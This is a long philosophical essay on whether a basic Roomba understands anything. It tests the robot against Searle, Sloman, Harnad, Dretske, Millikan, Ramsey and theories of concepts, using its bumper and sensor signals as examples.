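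Ford disputes this last step, and thinks Rapaport simply assumes that signals from sensors can acquire a meaning. Rapaport answers that they acquire it by association with other symbols, and that Ford must explain what makes an experience meaningful in the first place. But a critic could accept that everything Keller knew reached her through neurons, and still say that her neurons did more than stand in the right relations to one another, because they also made her feel the water.

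Harnad raises a different problem, which he calls symbol grounding. A dictionary defines each word using other words, so a reader who doesn't know any of them can look up one definition after another without learning what a single word means. Rapaport accepts that his system is closed in this way but says the brain is too.

Rapaport's theory may also make understanding too easy. He holds that people understand one system in terms of another that they already understand. To stop this from going on forever, he says that they must understand some system purely in terms of itself. But he also uses "syntax" so broadly that any collection of things with properties and relations to one another has one. The Roomba's stored numbers have a syntax in this sense, and so do the chairs in a kitchen. Rapaport restricts his claim to "suitable" handling of symbols by a system that understands language, which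 presumably excludes both. Anyone arguing that the Roomba understands something would need to explain what makes symbol handling suitable in a machine without language.

### How many conditions does a Roomba meet?

In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman treats "understanding" as a cluster of abilities and thinks people, animals and machines can have different selections of them. He considers it pointless to ask which are necessary for real understanding. Instead, he lists typical conditions for a system to use symbols with understanding and argues that even simple computers meet several. A Roomba contains a simple computer, so it can be checked against part of his list.

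| Sloman's condition | The basic Roomba |
|---|---|
| Symbols make the machine do particular things | The number 137 makes it drive |
| What a complex symbol expresses depends on its parts | Changing 200 to 100 in the command above halves the speed |
| Some symbols work as numbers | It counts collisions and adds up distances |
| Some instructions depend on a test | It spins left if only the right bumper bit is 1 |
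| The machine detects errors in its stored information and corrects them | Barely: it acts as if it is stuck after a very long run without a bump |
| The machine can extend its language | No |
| The machine can represent possibilities in order to plan | No |
| Information matters to the machine because it has desires of its own | Nothing in the program creates or changes desires |

From the first few conditions, Sloman concludes that computers themselves attach a primitive kind of meaning to their symbols, whatever people take the symbols to mean. He bases this on cause and effect. Roughly, a symbol denotes an action to a machine if it makes the machine perform that action. Similarly, an expression means to a machine that something is true if, in certain contexts, it makes the machine do certain things only when that thing is true.

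Under this second definition, the test for the right bumper bit means to the Roomba only that the bit is 1, because the robot spins left only when it is. The test doesn't mean that there is an obstacle, because the robot would also spin if grit jammed the bumper. Sloman says that reference to a machine's own memory is simpler than reference to the outside world, so a defender of (2) could accept his primitive meanings and still deny that the robot has the category *obstacle*.

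Sloman's account also has trouble with simpler machines. He says that card-sorters understand nothing, but by his first definition, a hole in a card would denote an action to the card-sorter, because it makes the machine drop the card into a particular tray. He could answer that a machine has to meet a significant number of his conditions, not just one. The Roomba meets more of them than a card-sorter does, but he doesn't say how many are enough, because he doesn't believe there is a clear boundary.

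Sloman himself asks what makes one signal in a computer mean "true" and another "false". Suppose part of a computer outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If 1 stands for "true", the part calculates "and", but if 1 stands for "false", it calculates "or", because it outputs "false" only when both inputs are false. Nothing in the part favours either reading. Sloman suggests that the difference might come from checking stored information for mistakes, or from true beliefs generally helping a system get what it wants. The basic Roomba does very little checking, and whether it wants anything is disputed.

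According to Sloman, the biggest shortcoming of existing computers is that nothing they process matters to them. He thinks a machine without desires of its own might still understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but not well enough to look after children. A robot vacuum is meant to be a servant, so lacking desires would not be a serious fault in it.

### Does understanding need a brain?

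Searle would deny that meeting a few of Sloman's conditions gives the Roomba any understanding. He agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German. But he thinks some things clearly understand nothing, including cars, adding machines and the thermostats that McCarthy credited with beliefs. According to Searle, people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because their tools are extensions of their own purposes.

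Searle argues that understanding depends on what brains do physically. He compares it to photosynthesis. A computer simulation of a leaf makes no sugar, and in his view a simulation of thinking produces no thought. He allows that Martians with brains made of different materials might also understand, and that people might one day build a thinking machine, as long as it had causal powers equal to those of a brain.

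According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle later came to hold that a state with original intentionality must at least be able to become conscious, and by 2010 he was describing the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness as well as intentionality. The encyclopedia points out that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift. Someone can accept that Searle doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean without accepting that knowing this requires a particular feeling.

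If Searle is right about brains or consciousness, the type of category the Roomba uses hardly matters. A Roomba with a category of chairs that it applied correctly in every room and could use to make plans would still understand nothing if it lacked the right causal powers. So someone who takes this view can reach the conclusion in (4), that the robot understands nothing, without discussing bumper bits. They only need to add that a plastic vacuum cleaner has neither a brain nor anything equivalent, which few people would dispute.

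Searle's view itself is much more controversial. He describes the relevant causal powers as those that can produce perception, understanding and other intentional phenomena. Rapaport complains that this description is either circular or empty, because it doesn't identify what in the brain produces these phenomena. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing meaning with consciousness of meaning. On Dennett's view, showing that a program can't produce consciousness of meaning wouldn't show that it can't produce meaning.

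Other critics ask how anyone could tell whether a system really understands or only behaves as if it does. People readily say that toddlers and dogs understand some words, and it isn't clear that this is a claim about hidden feelings. A creature that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing would find food and avoid predators just as well, so natural selection couldn't favour real understanding over the imitation. Searle replies that he is asking what people attribute to others when they say that others have minds, not how they know it. His reply is easier to accept for the Roomba than for a perfect imitation of a person, because the Roomba's behaviour gives little reason to suspect a mind.

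### Is the syntax really in the robot?

In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that syntax isn't a physical feature of a machine. Physics describes the voltages in a Roomba's processor, but people classify them as ones and zeros. Searle concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer, and that someone could interpret anything as performing a computation. He suggested that the molecules in a wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in their movements would match the program's structure.

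This is a problem for premise (1), that the robot acts only on syntactic and feature-based categories. The case against the Roomba assumes that engineers can find its syntax in the machine, whereas people read meaning into it. If Searle is right, people read both into it. This wouldn't help the robot understand anything, since it would have neither syntax nor meaning of its own. But (1) would no longer simply describe what is inside the robot.

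Several philosophers, including Ned Block and David Chalmers, think Searle's conclusion is too strong. They argue that a computer has to do more than pass through a series of states that somebody could match to a program. It must also be true that different input would have led to different states. The Roomba passes this test, but the wall that was matched to WordStar does not. If the chair leg hadn't been there, the Roomba's bumper would have stayed out, the voltage would not have changed and the wheels would have kept driving forward.

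People choose which voltage to call 1 and which to call 0, much as iRobot's engineers chose which number stands for the right side of the bumper. They don't choose whether pressing the bumper makes the robot turn. Premise (1) can therefore be restated without the ones and zeros, as the claim that the robot responds to certain physical states in the same way whatever they stand for.

The restated premise describes a physical machine, and a running machine can do things that a list of instructions can't. Chalmers parodies Searle's formal argument with one about baking: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The baking argument fails because it ignores the flour and the oven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if computers have meaningful states, the meaning must come from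 causes and effects. In a Roomba, those causes include the chair leg that pushes the bumper in.

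## Do sensors give the robot's signals a meaning?

Premise (2) implies that the bumper's connection to the chair leg doesn't give the robot's signal a meaning, because sorting things by the sensor readings they cause never amounts to a semantic category. But some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that meaning starts with this kind of sorting.

### From sorting to symbols

Harnad wanted a machine's symbols to mean something to the machine itself. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) illustrates his point with a book, whose words mean nothing to the book. He built on Searle's argument, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that he criticized only machines that work entirely with symbols, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks. Harnad hoped that a machine could escape the problem by connecting its symbols to its senses.

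*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises the account in Harnad's 1990 paper of how symbols could get their meaning from the senses. The senses produce an "iconic" representation, which varies smoothly with the input, as the image on a retina does. The system reduces this to a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. It then names these categories and combines the names to make further symbols. In Harnad's best-known example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

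The basic Roomba's cliff sensors do something like the sensory part of this. The stored strength of each reflection varies with the light, and the cliff bit keeps only the difference that matters for driving. So on Harnad's view, a feature-based category is one part of a semantic category. Anyone who contrasts the two, as in premise (2), still has to say which other parts the robot lacks.

One of them is learning. Harnad, in *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?*, describes how people learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They sample both kinds, guess, and find out whether they were right from a teacher or by getting sick. Eventually they find features that let them sort new mushrooms without help. But those features are reliable only for telling apart the kinds they have met. Someone who had picked mushrooms safely for years in Soviet Georgia could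 poison their guests in the American state of Georgia, where different toadstools grow.

Harnad also imagines a machine that sorts pictures of trees and animals by drawing a line across part of each picture. If the line crosses the image at least twice, the machine classifies it as an animal, and otherwise as a tree. It therefore misclassifies a tree with a forked trunk or a stork standing on one leg. Similarly, the Roomba's bumper distinguishes obstacles from open floor very well as long as only obstacles press it, but fails when a piece of grit does. A machine that learns could look for a better feature, but the basic Roomba can't, because engineers chose its features and its program gets no signal that a bump was a false alarm.

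Learning may not be essential, since Harnad accepts that many category boundaries are innate. But he also wants a system to describe things by combining names according to rules. The Roomba's program can check both bumper bits at once, but it has no names to combine into a description such as "a soft thing under the table".

Even a machine that did all this might not satisfy Harnad, who calls his model a theory of sorting and labelling rather than a theory of meaning. He says only that a device that could sort, label and describe things, and respond properly to descriptions, might be impossible to tell apart from one that really had meanings. In the title of a 2007 paper, cited in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Harnad and Scherzer advise researchers to "scale up to the robotic Turing test" before worrying about feeling. To pass that test, a robot would have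 to handle both objects and words so well that nobody could tell its performance from a person's.

Researchers disagree about how much of the grounding problem remains. The roboticist Luc Steels declared it solved, at least to some extent, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025). *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it starts from a mistaken picture of minds as symbol systems. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) argues that Harnad was concerned with connecting symbols to physical things, and that no proposal has yet explained aboutness in general. An engineer can use a camera to connect the word "cup" to cups without explaining why the robot's state is about cups and not about cup-shaped patches of light, and the same question arises for the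 signal from a Roomba's bumper.

### Wall, obstacle or bumper?

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with reliable connections between things. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, uses his example of a compass. The Earth's magnetic field makes the needle point north whether or not anyone reads it. Dretske concluded that the needle is about magnetic north in a very modest sense, and that this aboutness, or intentionality, is original because it doesn't depend on a user. By the same reasoning, the Roomba's bumper signal has some original intentionality.

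But a compass can't be wrong in the way a belief can. If someone puts a strong magnet next to it, the needle lines up with the magnet's field, so it still indicates the direction of the field around it. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, sets out Dretske's strict definition of indication. An internal state *v* carries the information that *i* is the case when

P(*i* | *v*) = 1

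This means that whenever *v* occurs, *i* is certain to be the case. Suppose a state in a person's brain occurs when they see a cow, but sometimes also when they see a horse. It then carries the information that there is a cow or a horse. Anything else that triggers the state must be added to its content too, so it never indicates anything false. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a long "or" statement.

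The table applies the problem to the bumper signal. It includes two kinds of jam, one where grit holds the bumper in and one where the switch sticks after the bumper has sprung back out.

| Possible content | Robot hits a wall | Robot hits a cat | Grit holds the bumper in | Switch sticks with the bumper out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wall" | Correct | Error | Error | Error |
| "Solid obstacle" | Correct | Correct | Error | Error |
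| "Bumper pressed" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Error |

The robot turns in all four cases, so watching it won't reveal which row is right. Someone could also add a row for "wall or cat or grit or stuck switch", and then none of the four cases would count as an error. On Dretske's strict definition, the signal carries only the information that one of the four cases holds.

A looser definition, based on how often the signal and something else occur together, doesn't solve the problem. In an invented example, an engineer records 1,000 bumper signals and finds that walls caused 380, furniture 600, people and pets 15, grit 4 and a stuck switch 1. The signal occurs with a wall 38% of the time, with a solid obstacle 99.5% of the time and with a pressed bumper 99.9% of the time. If the signal meant whatever it correlated with best, it would mean "bumper pressed", because the bumper is closer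 to the switch than the furniture is.

The correlations would also change from house to house. In an empty ballroom, almost every bump would be with a wall, so "wall" would match the bump signal nearly as well as "solid obstacle". But moving the robot there presumably wouldn't change what the signal means.

The philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed that a representation needs at least two inputs that converge on one probable event, and that the result must affect behaviour or another representation. *Making a Thinking Robot* (Grundy, 1991), a Stanford thesis written for Dretske, describes Lloyd's imaginary vehicle Squint, which moves away from light. Squint cannot detect a faulty reading with a single light sensor, but extra sensors let it check one reading against another.

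The Roomba's right bumper bit fails this test because it depends on one sensor. The patent's method of estimating the point of contact might pass, because it compares the timing of two sensors. But both sensors are on the same bumper, so grit that holds the bumper in could set off both. Grundy also doubts that Lloyd's simple vehicles represent anything.

### What a function adds

A broken clock is wrong about the time because clocks are for telling the time. Likewise, if a signal has a function, what sets it off can differ from what is supposed to set it off. The Roomba's designers gave it a bumper so that it would turn away from things in its path. Turning is useful at a wall or a chair leg, but not when grit has jammed the bumper on an open floor.

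This favours "solid obstacle" over the other rows of the table. "Wall" is too narrow, because the designers also wanted the robot to get around furniture. "Bumper pressed" leaves out why they cared about the bumper. If the signal means "solid obstacle", the grit causes a genuine error but the cat doesn't. However, theories of content differ on where functions come from and whether a designer's purpose is enough.

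For Dretske, learning turns indication into representation. Rupert explains this with the state that cows and horses both set off. Suppose the state sometimes leads a person to fetch a milking stool. Fetching the stool succeeds only when there is a cow, and each success strengthens the connection between the state and the action. The state eventually controls the action because it indicated cows, and so it comes to represent cows. If a horse later sets it off, the person misrepresents the horse as a cow.

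Dretske also wanted to explain how content could affect behaviour. According to the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi notes, a vending machine responds to a coin's size, weight and material, not its value, so a worthless metal disc with the same physical properties works just as well. The Roomba's wheels likewise respond to a signal's voltage rather than its meaning, so a jam that produces the right voltage triggers the same response, as the disc does in the vending machine.

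Dretske accepted that physical properties trigger behaviour, but he argued that content can still be a structuring cause, which explains why a system has one chain of causes and effects instead of another. In the milking example, physical changes in the brain make the person walk to the stool. Those changes lead to the stool and not to a saddle because they indicated cows in the past.

Engineers connected the Roomba's bumper to its wheels because they knew that a pressed bumper usually means an obstacle. The signal's link to obstacles therefore helps explain why the robot turns, but only because the engineers knew about it. The robot never learned that turning works, and successful turns don't strengthen the rule. By Dretske's standard, the bumper signal indicates something but doesn't represent an obstacle for the robot.

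Millikan's theory doesn't require learning. Mendelovici (2012) explains in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that, for Millikan, a state represents the conditions that made acting on such states useful to the organism's ancestors. Suppose food set off a certain state in those ancestors, and eating the food helped them survive. The state would represent food on another theory based on evolution, but on Millikan's it might represent a good source of nutrients, because the nutrients made eating worthwhile.

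This suggests that the bumper's signal means something closer to "blocked here" than to "solid obstacle", because turning helps only if the robot can't go forward. A cat that runs away at the first touch is solid enough to press the bumper, but the robot doesn't need to turn, because the path is clear again a moment later.

A Roomba has no biological ancestors, although iRobot kept copying parts that worked into new models, which is a little like natural selection. Millikan also allows artifacts to get functions from their makers' intentions. On this approach, the bumper signal can be wrong, and the robot has a semantic category in a minimal sense. This refutes the "only" in premise (1) but not premise (2), because sorting by features still isn't enough without the function.

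Critics can reply that a function assigned by designers gives the robot only derived intentionality, like that of a fuel gauge. They can accept that "solid obstacle" is the best description of the signal and still hold that the mistake is only a mistake relative to what the designers wanted.

Others object to making content depend on history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, a blog post, discusses the thought experiment of Swampman, an exact physical copy of a human that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman would laugh if someone tickled him, and many people think he would have thoughts. But no learning or evolution gave his states a function, so on Dretske's and Millikan's theories they have no content. A Roomba that formed in the same way would turn at chair legs like any other, but on these theories a signal caused by grit in its bumper wouldn't count as an error.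 This is easier to accept than the conclusion about Swampman, because it is much less obvious that even an ordinary Roomba's states have content.

### Is a robot that stops early wrong about the room?

The forum users' claim about room size is a harder test. Suppose, for illustration, that a Roomba without a camera records the longest distance it travels without a bump and cleans for ten minutes per metre of that distance. In an empty room four metres by three, the longest distance could be close to the five-metre diagonal, so the robot would clean for about 50 minutes.

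The owner then leaves a cardboard box in the middle of the floor. It covers only one of the room's twelve square metres, but it shortens the robot's longest run to three metres. The robot stops after 30 minutes and leaves one corner dirty. Has it misrepresented the size of the room?

The stored number is correct if it is about the longest run, because the robot travelled at most three metres between bumps, but badly wrong if it is about the size of the room. A rectangular room with a three-metre diagonal has an area of at most 4.5 square metres. The designers' reason for recording the longest run would support the second reading, since larger rooms usually allow longer runs.

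But the number's function might simply be to stop the robot at a suitable time. If so, the robot has failed to do its job without getting the size of the room wrong. Similarly, we can call a kettle faulty for switching off too early without saying that it misrepresents the water's temperature.

If the program used the number only to set the cleaning time, saying that the robot took the room to be small would add very little to saying that it stopped after 30 minutes. But if the program also used the number to choose a cleaning pattern and to show the owner the floor area, one mistake about size would explain several failures.

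Mendelovici argues that theories based on causes and correlations have trouble with states that are always wrong in the same way. For example, if objects didn't really have colours, a person who always misrepresented their car as red could still find it in a car park by looking for red, because the error is consistent. But on a theory that bases content on what a state tracks when it is useful, the person's state would represent whatever it tracked, so it would not count as an error.

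If engineers developed the cleaning rule in empty rooms, they could treat the box as an exception that leads to an error about size. But if they developed it in ordinary homes, where beds and tables regularly shorten the runs, the number might mean something like "this much open floor". That would be fairly accurate with the box there, and the error would be in the rule that converts open floor into cleaning time.

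Dretske would still ask whether the robot had learned to use the number. An engineer could build a robot that did. It would measure how much dirt it was still picking up when the time ran out and adjust the minutes per metre accordingly. Some of the number's control over the robot's behaviour would then come from learning.

Even so, this might be a very limited kind of representation. Lockery and Stich (1989) argue in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* that Dretske's analysis implies that simple conditioning in animals involves mental representation, but that the analysis leaves out features human representation must have.

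### Could the signal be only a relay?

All these attempts to find the signal's content assume that it has some. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that many supposed representations don't function as representations. He says that anyone who calls a physical state a representation has to explain how it serves as one, which he calls the job-description challenge. In his view, a state that merely responds to a stimulus and causes something else to happen fails the challenge because it is only a relay.

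Ramsey illustrates this with imaginary cars that have to get around an S-shaped track. In one, pushing a rod inwards turns the steering wheel in the opposite direction. We can explain how the car steers by describing the rod and the wheel, and adding that the rod represents the side of the track explains nothing more. The Roomba's bumper works much like the rod, except that electronics connect it to the wheels. An engineer could replace every comment about an "obstacle on the right" in the robot's code with "right switch closed" and still explain each turn.

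Ramsey doesn't think having a function is enough to make the relay a representation. According to Rupert, Ramsey notes that thermostats and immune systems also contain states that respond reliably to something and play a useful part, and he doesn't think those states represent anything. This would count against the idea that the bumper's content comes from its designers' purposes.

Rupert replies that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that molecular biology has no special explanations of its own. Electrostatic forces help to explain how cells copy DNA into RNA, even though these forces occur throughout nature. In the same way, detection can happen everywhere and still play a special role in a mind.

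Rupert thinks that a detector becomes a mental representation when it helps a larger system produce intelligent behaviour by tracking the things the behaviour is directed at. Its role must also depend on distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from errors. For example, cells in the visual system that respond to edges at a particular angle help a person see a table. The person might then put a cup on it or use it to bar the door. The cells contribute to both actions but don't produce either by themselves.

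The Roomba meets some of these conditions surprisingly well. Its bumper tracks the things the robot turns away from. The same bumper signal can cause different responses, such as ending a spiral, lining the robot up with a new wall or changing the average distance between bumps. Rupert's examples of cognitive processing even include storing binary code at a memory address, which the Roomba's processor does constantly.

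The condition about intelligent behaviour is harder for the Roomba to meet. Rupert's examples include holding a conversation, playing games and designing buildings, and a random turn away from a chair leg has little in common with these. He leaves open whether detectors outside minds represent anything. So his reply answers Ramsey's objection for detectors in brains, but it doesn't show that the Roomba's bumper is more than a relay.

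Rupert's treatment of mistakes also works less well for the Roomba. He imagines someone who says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. A psychologist could decide that the person's internal state means "John or Tom". That reading would fit what has happened so far, but it would probably predict new situations less accurately than the simpler reading, "John". The psychologist therefore has a reason to call the greeting a mistake.

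For the bumper, it is simpler and more accurate to predict the robot's behaviour from whether the switch is closed than from the meaning "obstacle". If grit presses the bumper in the middle of an empty floor, someone who takes the signal to mean "obstacle" might expect the robot to drive on. But the robot turns whenever the switch is closed, whether by an obstacle, grit or a fault. We can therefore predict the turn without saying that the robot mistook the grit for an obstacle.

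According to the blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, the philosophers Dan Hutto and Erik Myin argue that Brooks's robots of the 1980s show that some simple abilities don't need representations, and suggest that most of cognition might not need them either. The post objects that such explanations have so far failed to extend to more sophisticated abilities. This is a good objection where human minds are concerned, but it gives no reason to think that the signals from a Roomba's bumper represent anything.

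### Robots that learned from their own sensors

Around the time iRobot was developing the Roomba, Paul Cohen and his colleagues at the University of Massachusetts were trying to build a robot whose signals meant something to the robot itself. In *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, Cohen and Beal (1999) complain that people fall for a "semantic illusion" when they give a program inputs they find meaningful, get back outputs they find meaningful, and conclude that the program understands. A medical program can produce the word "meningitis" from "stiff neck" and "headache" even though the words mean almost nothing to it. "All meanings are our meanings", they write. They would say the same of a robot that avoids walls because a programmer told it how.

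Their own robot, a Pioneer 1, started with a few simple activities, such as moving, turning and opening its gripper. The researchers also gave it something like curiosity, a drive to explore whatever it hadn't done recently or didn't recognise. As it moved around, it recorded about 40 sensor values ten times a second.

*Robot Baby 2001* (Cohen, Oates and colleagues, 2001) describes how a program found patterns in such recordings. It compared episodes by stretching or compressing them in time, so that a slow approach to an object could match a fast one. It then grouped similar episodes and chose a typical member of each group as a prototype. The prototypes represented events such as passing an object or bumping into a wall. The program's groups closely matched a human judge's grouping of the same episodes.

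Matt Schmill, a doctoral student on the project, used the prototypes for planning. The robot learned how likely each action was to take it from one situation to another, and used these probabilities to reach states where it could perform other actions. It planned more often and more reliably as it gained experience. Its sensor patterns therefore indicated something about its situation and came to guide its actions through learning. This is much closer to what Dretske required than anything in the basic Roomba.

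Planning also let the robot check its own results. Cohen and Beal imagine it planning to reach an object by turning its wheels in opposite directions. It would spin on the spot, and could detect without a person's help that it hadn't reached the object. In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard similarly argues that complex robots can have representations that are true or false for the robots themselves, because of how they interact with the world. When a basic Roomba turns and immediately hits something else, it just responds to the new bump, with no expectation that could have turned out to be false.

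The Massachusetts robot still depended heavily on people, who divided its recordings into episodes by hand. Its prototypes were also limited. The one for rolling past a cup contained nothing that stood for the cup, so it couldn't help the robot obey an instruction to turn towards the cup.

Tim Oates wrote a program that went further by linking spoken words to objects. It learned "square", for example, by finding that the word was more likely to be heard when an object's ratio of height to width was near 1. The program learned enough for a robot to respond to spoken commands, but the researchers had supplied its method for picking out objects.

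Another program searched 22,535 sets of readings for patterns in conditions such as "touch", "push" and "move forward". It found that the robot typically drove quickly towards an object, stopped when its sonar detected it, and then moved forward more slowly. Cohen and colleagues didn't count this pattern as meaningful, because the robot never used it to decide what to do.

The project applied Dretske's theory more than it tested it. Cohen and colleagues adopted his idea that a meaningful representation must reliably indicate something and guide action. They rejected learning as part of the definition but kept it as a practical goal. Without a learning requirement, the standard is easy to meet. They say sonar readings that warn of a collision are meaningful to a mobile robot because it can use them, and the same would apply to the Roomba's bumper signal. But they admit that some representations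 that meet their standard are meaningful only to an engineer.

In *What are contentful mental states?*, Cohen and Litch (1999) criticise Dretske more directly, arguing that he relies on a distinction between kinds of representation that researchers can't maintain in practice when studying robots. What the Massachusetts robot learned is hard to separate from what people gave it. It learned its prototypes from its own experience, but people chose its sensors, its learning method and its curiosity. Cohen and Beal complain that engineers who train machines with rewards often adjust the rewards until they get the outputs they want, which makes the meanings the engineers' again.

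Cohen and Beal suggest that, to their robot, "table leg" evokes abrupt deceleration and complicated attempts to get free. A basic Roomba may go through much the same thing at a chair leg, but it keeps only a slightly different average distance between bumps. Even Cohen and Beal's learning robot, which had learned how its sensors respond when it drives into a wall, "has no concept of wall".

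## What separates sorting things from having concepts of them?

If Cohen and Beal's learning robot has no concept of a wall, the basic Roomba presumably has none either. But suppose the Roomba's bumper signal means "solid obstacle" because its designers gave it that function. Under premise (3), understanding requires semantic categories, and a system with a semantic category represents a thing as being of some kind. The bumper signal might not do this, even if it can be right or wrong.

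One way to represent a wall as a wall is to have a concept of walls. A concept is a way of thinking about a kind of thing that a thinker can use in many thoughts, even when no such thing is present. Even this rough definition is open to dispute. In *The Conceptual Mind*, a review of a collection of papers on concepts, Genone finds it hard to name a basic scientific concept that experts argue about more. But philosophers have proposed several tests for having a concept, and we can try each on a robot that turns when it hits a wall.

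### Knowing what follows

Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation* explains that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought observing something takes two abilities. The first is to respond reliably in different ways to different things. Even a piece of iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a sense it sorts its surroundings into two kinds. Thermostats and land mines do the same. Brandom says that any device that can avoid obstacles has this sort of awareness, so the Roomba clearly has the first ability.

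The second ability is to apply concepts. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" in exactly the situations where a person would say it. The person also knows that red things are coloured, that scarlet things are red, and that being red rules out being green. The parrot knows none of this, so its words mean nothing to it, although a listener could learn something from them, as from a measuring instrument. For Sellars and Brandom, grasping a concept is know-how, the ability to tell what follows from a claim, what would be evidence for it and what is incompatible with it.

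Someone who walks into a wall in the dark can conclude that there is no open floor ahead, that the door must be somewhere else, and that there may be another room on the far side. The Roomba's program goes straight from the bumper bit to a turn. Its arbiter stops "drive forward" and "spin left" from both reaching the motors, which is the closest the program comes to treating two things as incompatible, but these are commands and neither is evidence for or against anything.

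An engineer could easily add rules that set an "obstacle" bit whenever a "wall" bit is 1, and clear an "open floor" bit whenever the "obstacle" bit is 1. It is hard to say how many such rules the robot would need to have concepts. Brandom also holds that making a claim means committing oneself to it and being open to demands for reasons. The new rules would let the program set one bit based on another, but the robot still wouldn't be committed to anything.

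Sellars's story about a tie shop shows what this commitment involves. John works in the shop and is good at naming colours until someone installs electric lights. Ties he calls green indoors turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green", which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without claiming that it is. He can do this only because he has other beliefs, such as that electric light can change how colours look.

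A robot with grit in its bumper would be in John's position if it could register a bump but hold back from concluding that it had hit an obstacle. The Roomba comes closest when a long press on its bumper triggers a large turn. But it makes this turn whether grit has jammed the bumper or a sofa has trapped the robot, so the long press doesn't make it doubt that there is an obstacle.

Brandom's test depends on a controversial theory of meaning. His critics accept that the meaning of a word like "and" might consist in the inferences it allows, but find this much less plausible for a word like "bird".

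### Thinking about other things, and about absent ones

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different test, called the generality constraint. If someone can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad, they must also be able to think that Harry is happy and that John is sad. More generally, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G* for every property *G* they have an idea of, leaving aside combinations that make no sense. This is because a thought has parts. Someone who could think "John is happy" but had no idea what it would be for anyone else to be happy wouldn't have the concept of happiness.

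The Roomba reports bumps and wheel drops in one byte, with separate bits for the left and right of each. This pattern of two kinds of event combined with two sides exists only in the engineers' labels, so it doesn't show that the Roomba has concepts. The two right-hand bits share no part that stands for "right", and each gets its value from its own sensor. If an engineer disconnected three of the sensors, the fourth bit would work exactly as before.

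The robot's motor commands have parts that recombine, because the program can pair any permitted speed with any permitted turn. But they are instructions to the wheels and don't describe a wall or anything else. To pass Evans's test, the robot would have to be able to use the same idea of a wall in "the wall is on the left", "the wall is dirty" and "the wall wasn't here yesterday".

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp relaxes Evans's test by requiring a creature with concepts to be capable of many of the possible combinations, but not all of them. She adds that it must be able to think them when it isn't faced with the things they are about. If its surroundings triggered every combination, the creature would get little use from being able to recombine its concepts.

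Shea (2022) suggests that researchers may have neglected this point because most experiments on concepts show people something and ask them to respond, which makes most of the research about categorization. But people also use concepts to work out what to do or what is true when nothing in front of them prompts it. For example, Shea's concept of Paris lets him recall that Paris is the capital of France. Margolis, in *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, agrees that recent work has focused too narrowly on categorization. By this standard, people debating whether a Roomba understands anything have perhaps focused too much on how it responds when it hits a wall, rather than on how it can use information about the wall afterwards.

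The Roomba's running average of the distance between bumps still affects its movements when it isn't touching anything. But after ten more bumps, the old average accounts for less than 6% of the new one. The robot also uses the average only to choose movements. A person lying in bed can wonder whether a bookcase would fit against the wall downstairs, but the Roomba can't use its average to consider a wall it isn't about to meet.

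The philosopher Quilty-Dunn denies that concepts must be usable in the absence of a stimulus. He thinks concepts are representations of a certain kind, and that having them requires no particular mental ability. In his view, perception produces representations of objects that already have the structure of a statement, and creatures had these before they could use them in inference. This theory requires less for having concepts, but it gives little support to the idea that a Roomba has them. A statement needs one part to pick out a thing and another to describe it, and a single bumper bit has no such parts.

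### Registering a wall and perceiving one

Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, thinks representation begins with perception, which doesn't require concepts. His paper *Perception* (2014) separates representation in this sense from the looser kinds that other philosophers explain through information, causes or functions. A plant or a thermostat can register light or heat without perceiving anything.

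Burge holds that constancy is the mark of perception. In Schwarz's summary of Burge's work, a perceptual state characterizes an object in a way that abstracts from the circumstances of the moment. When a person walks towards a door, the door's image on the retina grows, but the door doesn't seem to get bigger. Likewise, a white plate still looks white at dusk.

The Roomba's wall sensor shows why this is an achievement. Suppose, to simplify, that the strength of the reflection *s* depends only on how reflective the wall is, *ρ*, and on its distance in centimetres, *d*:

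*s* = *ρ* / *d*²

A pale wall with a reflectivity of 0.8 gives a reading of 0.2 from two centimetres away. A dark wall with a reflectivity of 0.2 gives the same reading from one centimetre away, so a single reading can't show which wall is there. But if the robot moved half a centimetre closer, the reading would rise to about 0.36 for the pale wall and to 0.8 for the dark one. A program that compared the readings before and after the move, and tracked how far the robot had moved, could work out both the wall's distance and its reflectivity. It could then treat the wall as the same wall even as the readings changed.

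The basic Roomba doesn't achieve constancy, even though it counts its wheel turns. Its wall-following program checks only whether there is a reflection. The bumper doesn't provide constancy either, because nothing in the program connects two bumps against the same wall.

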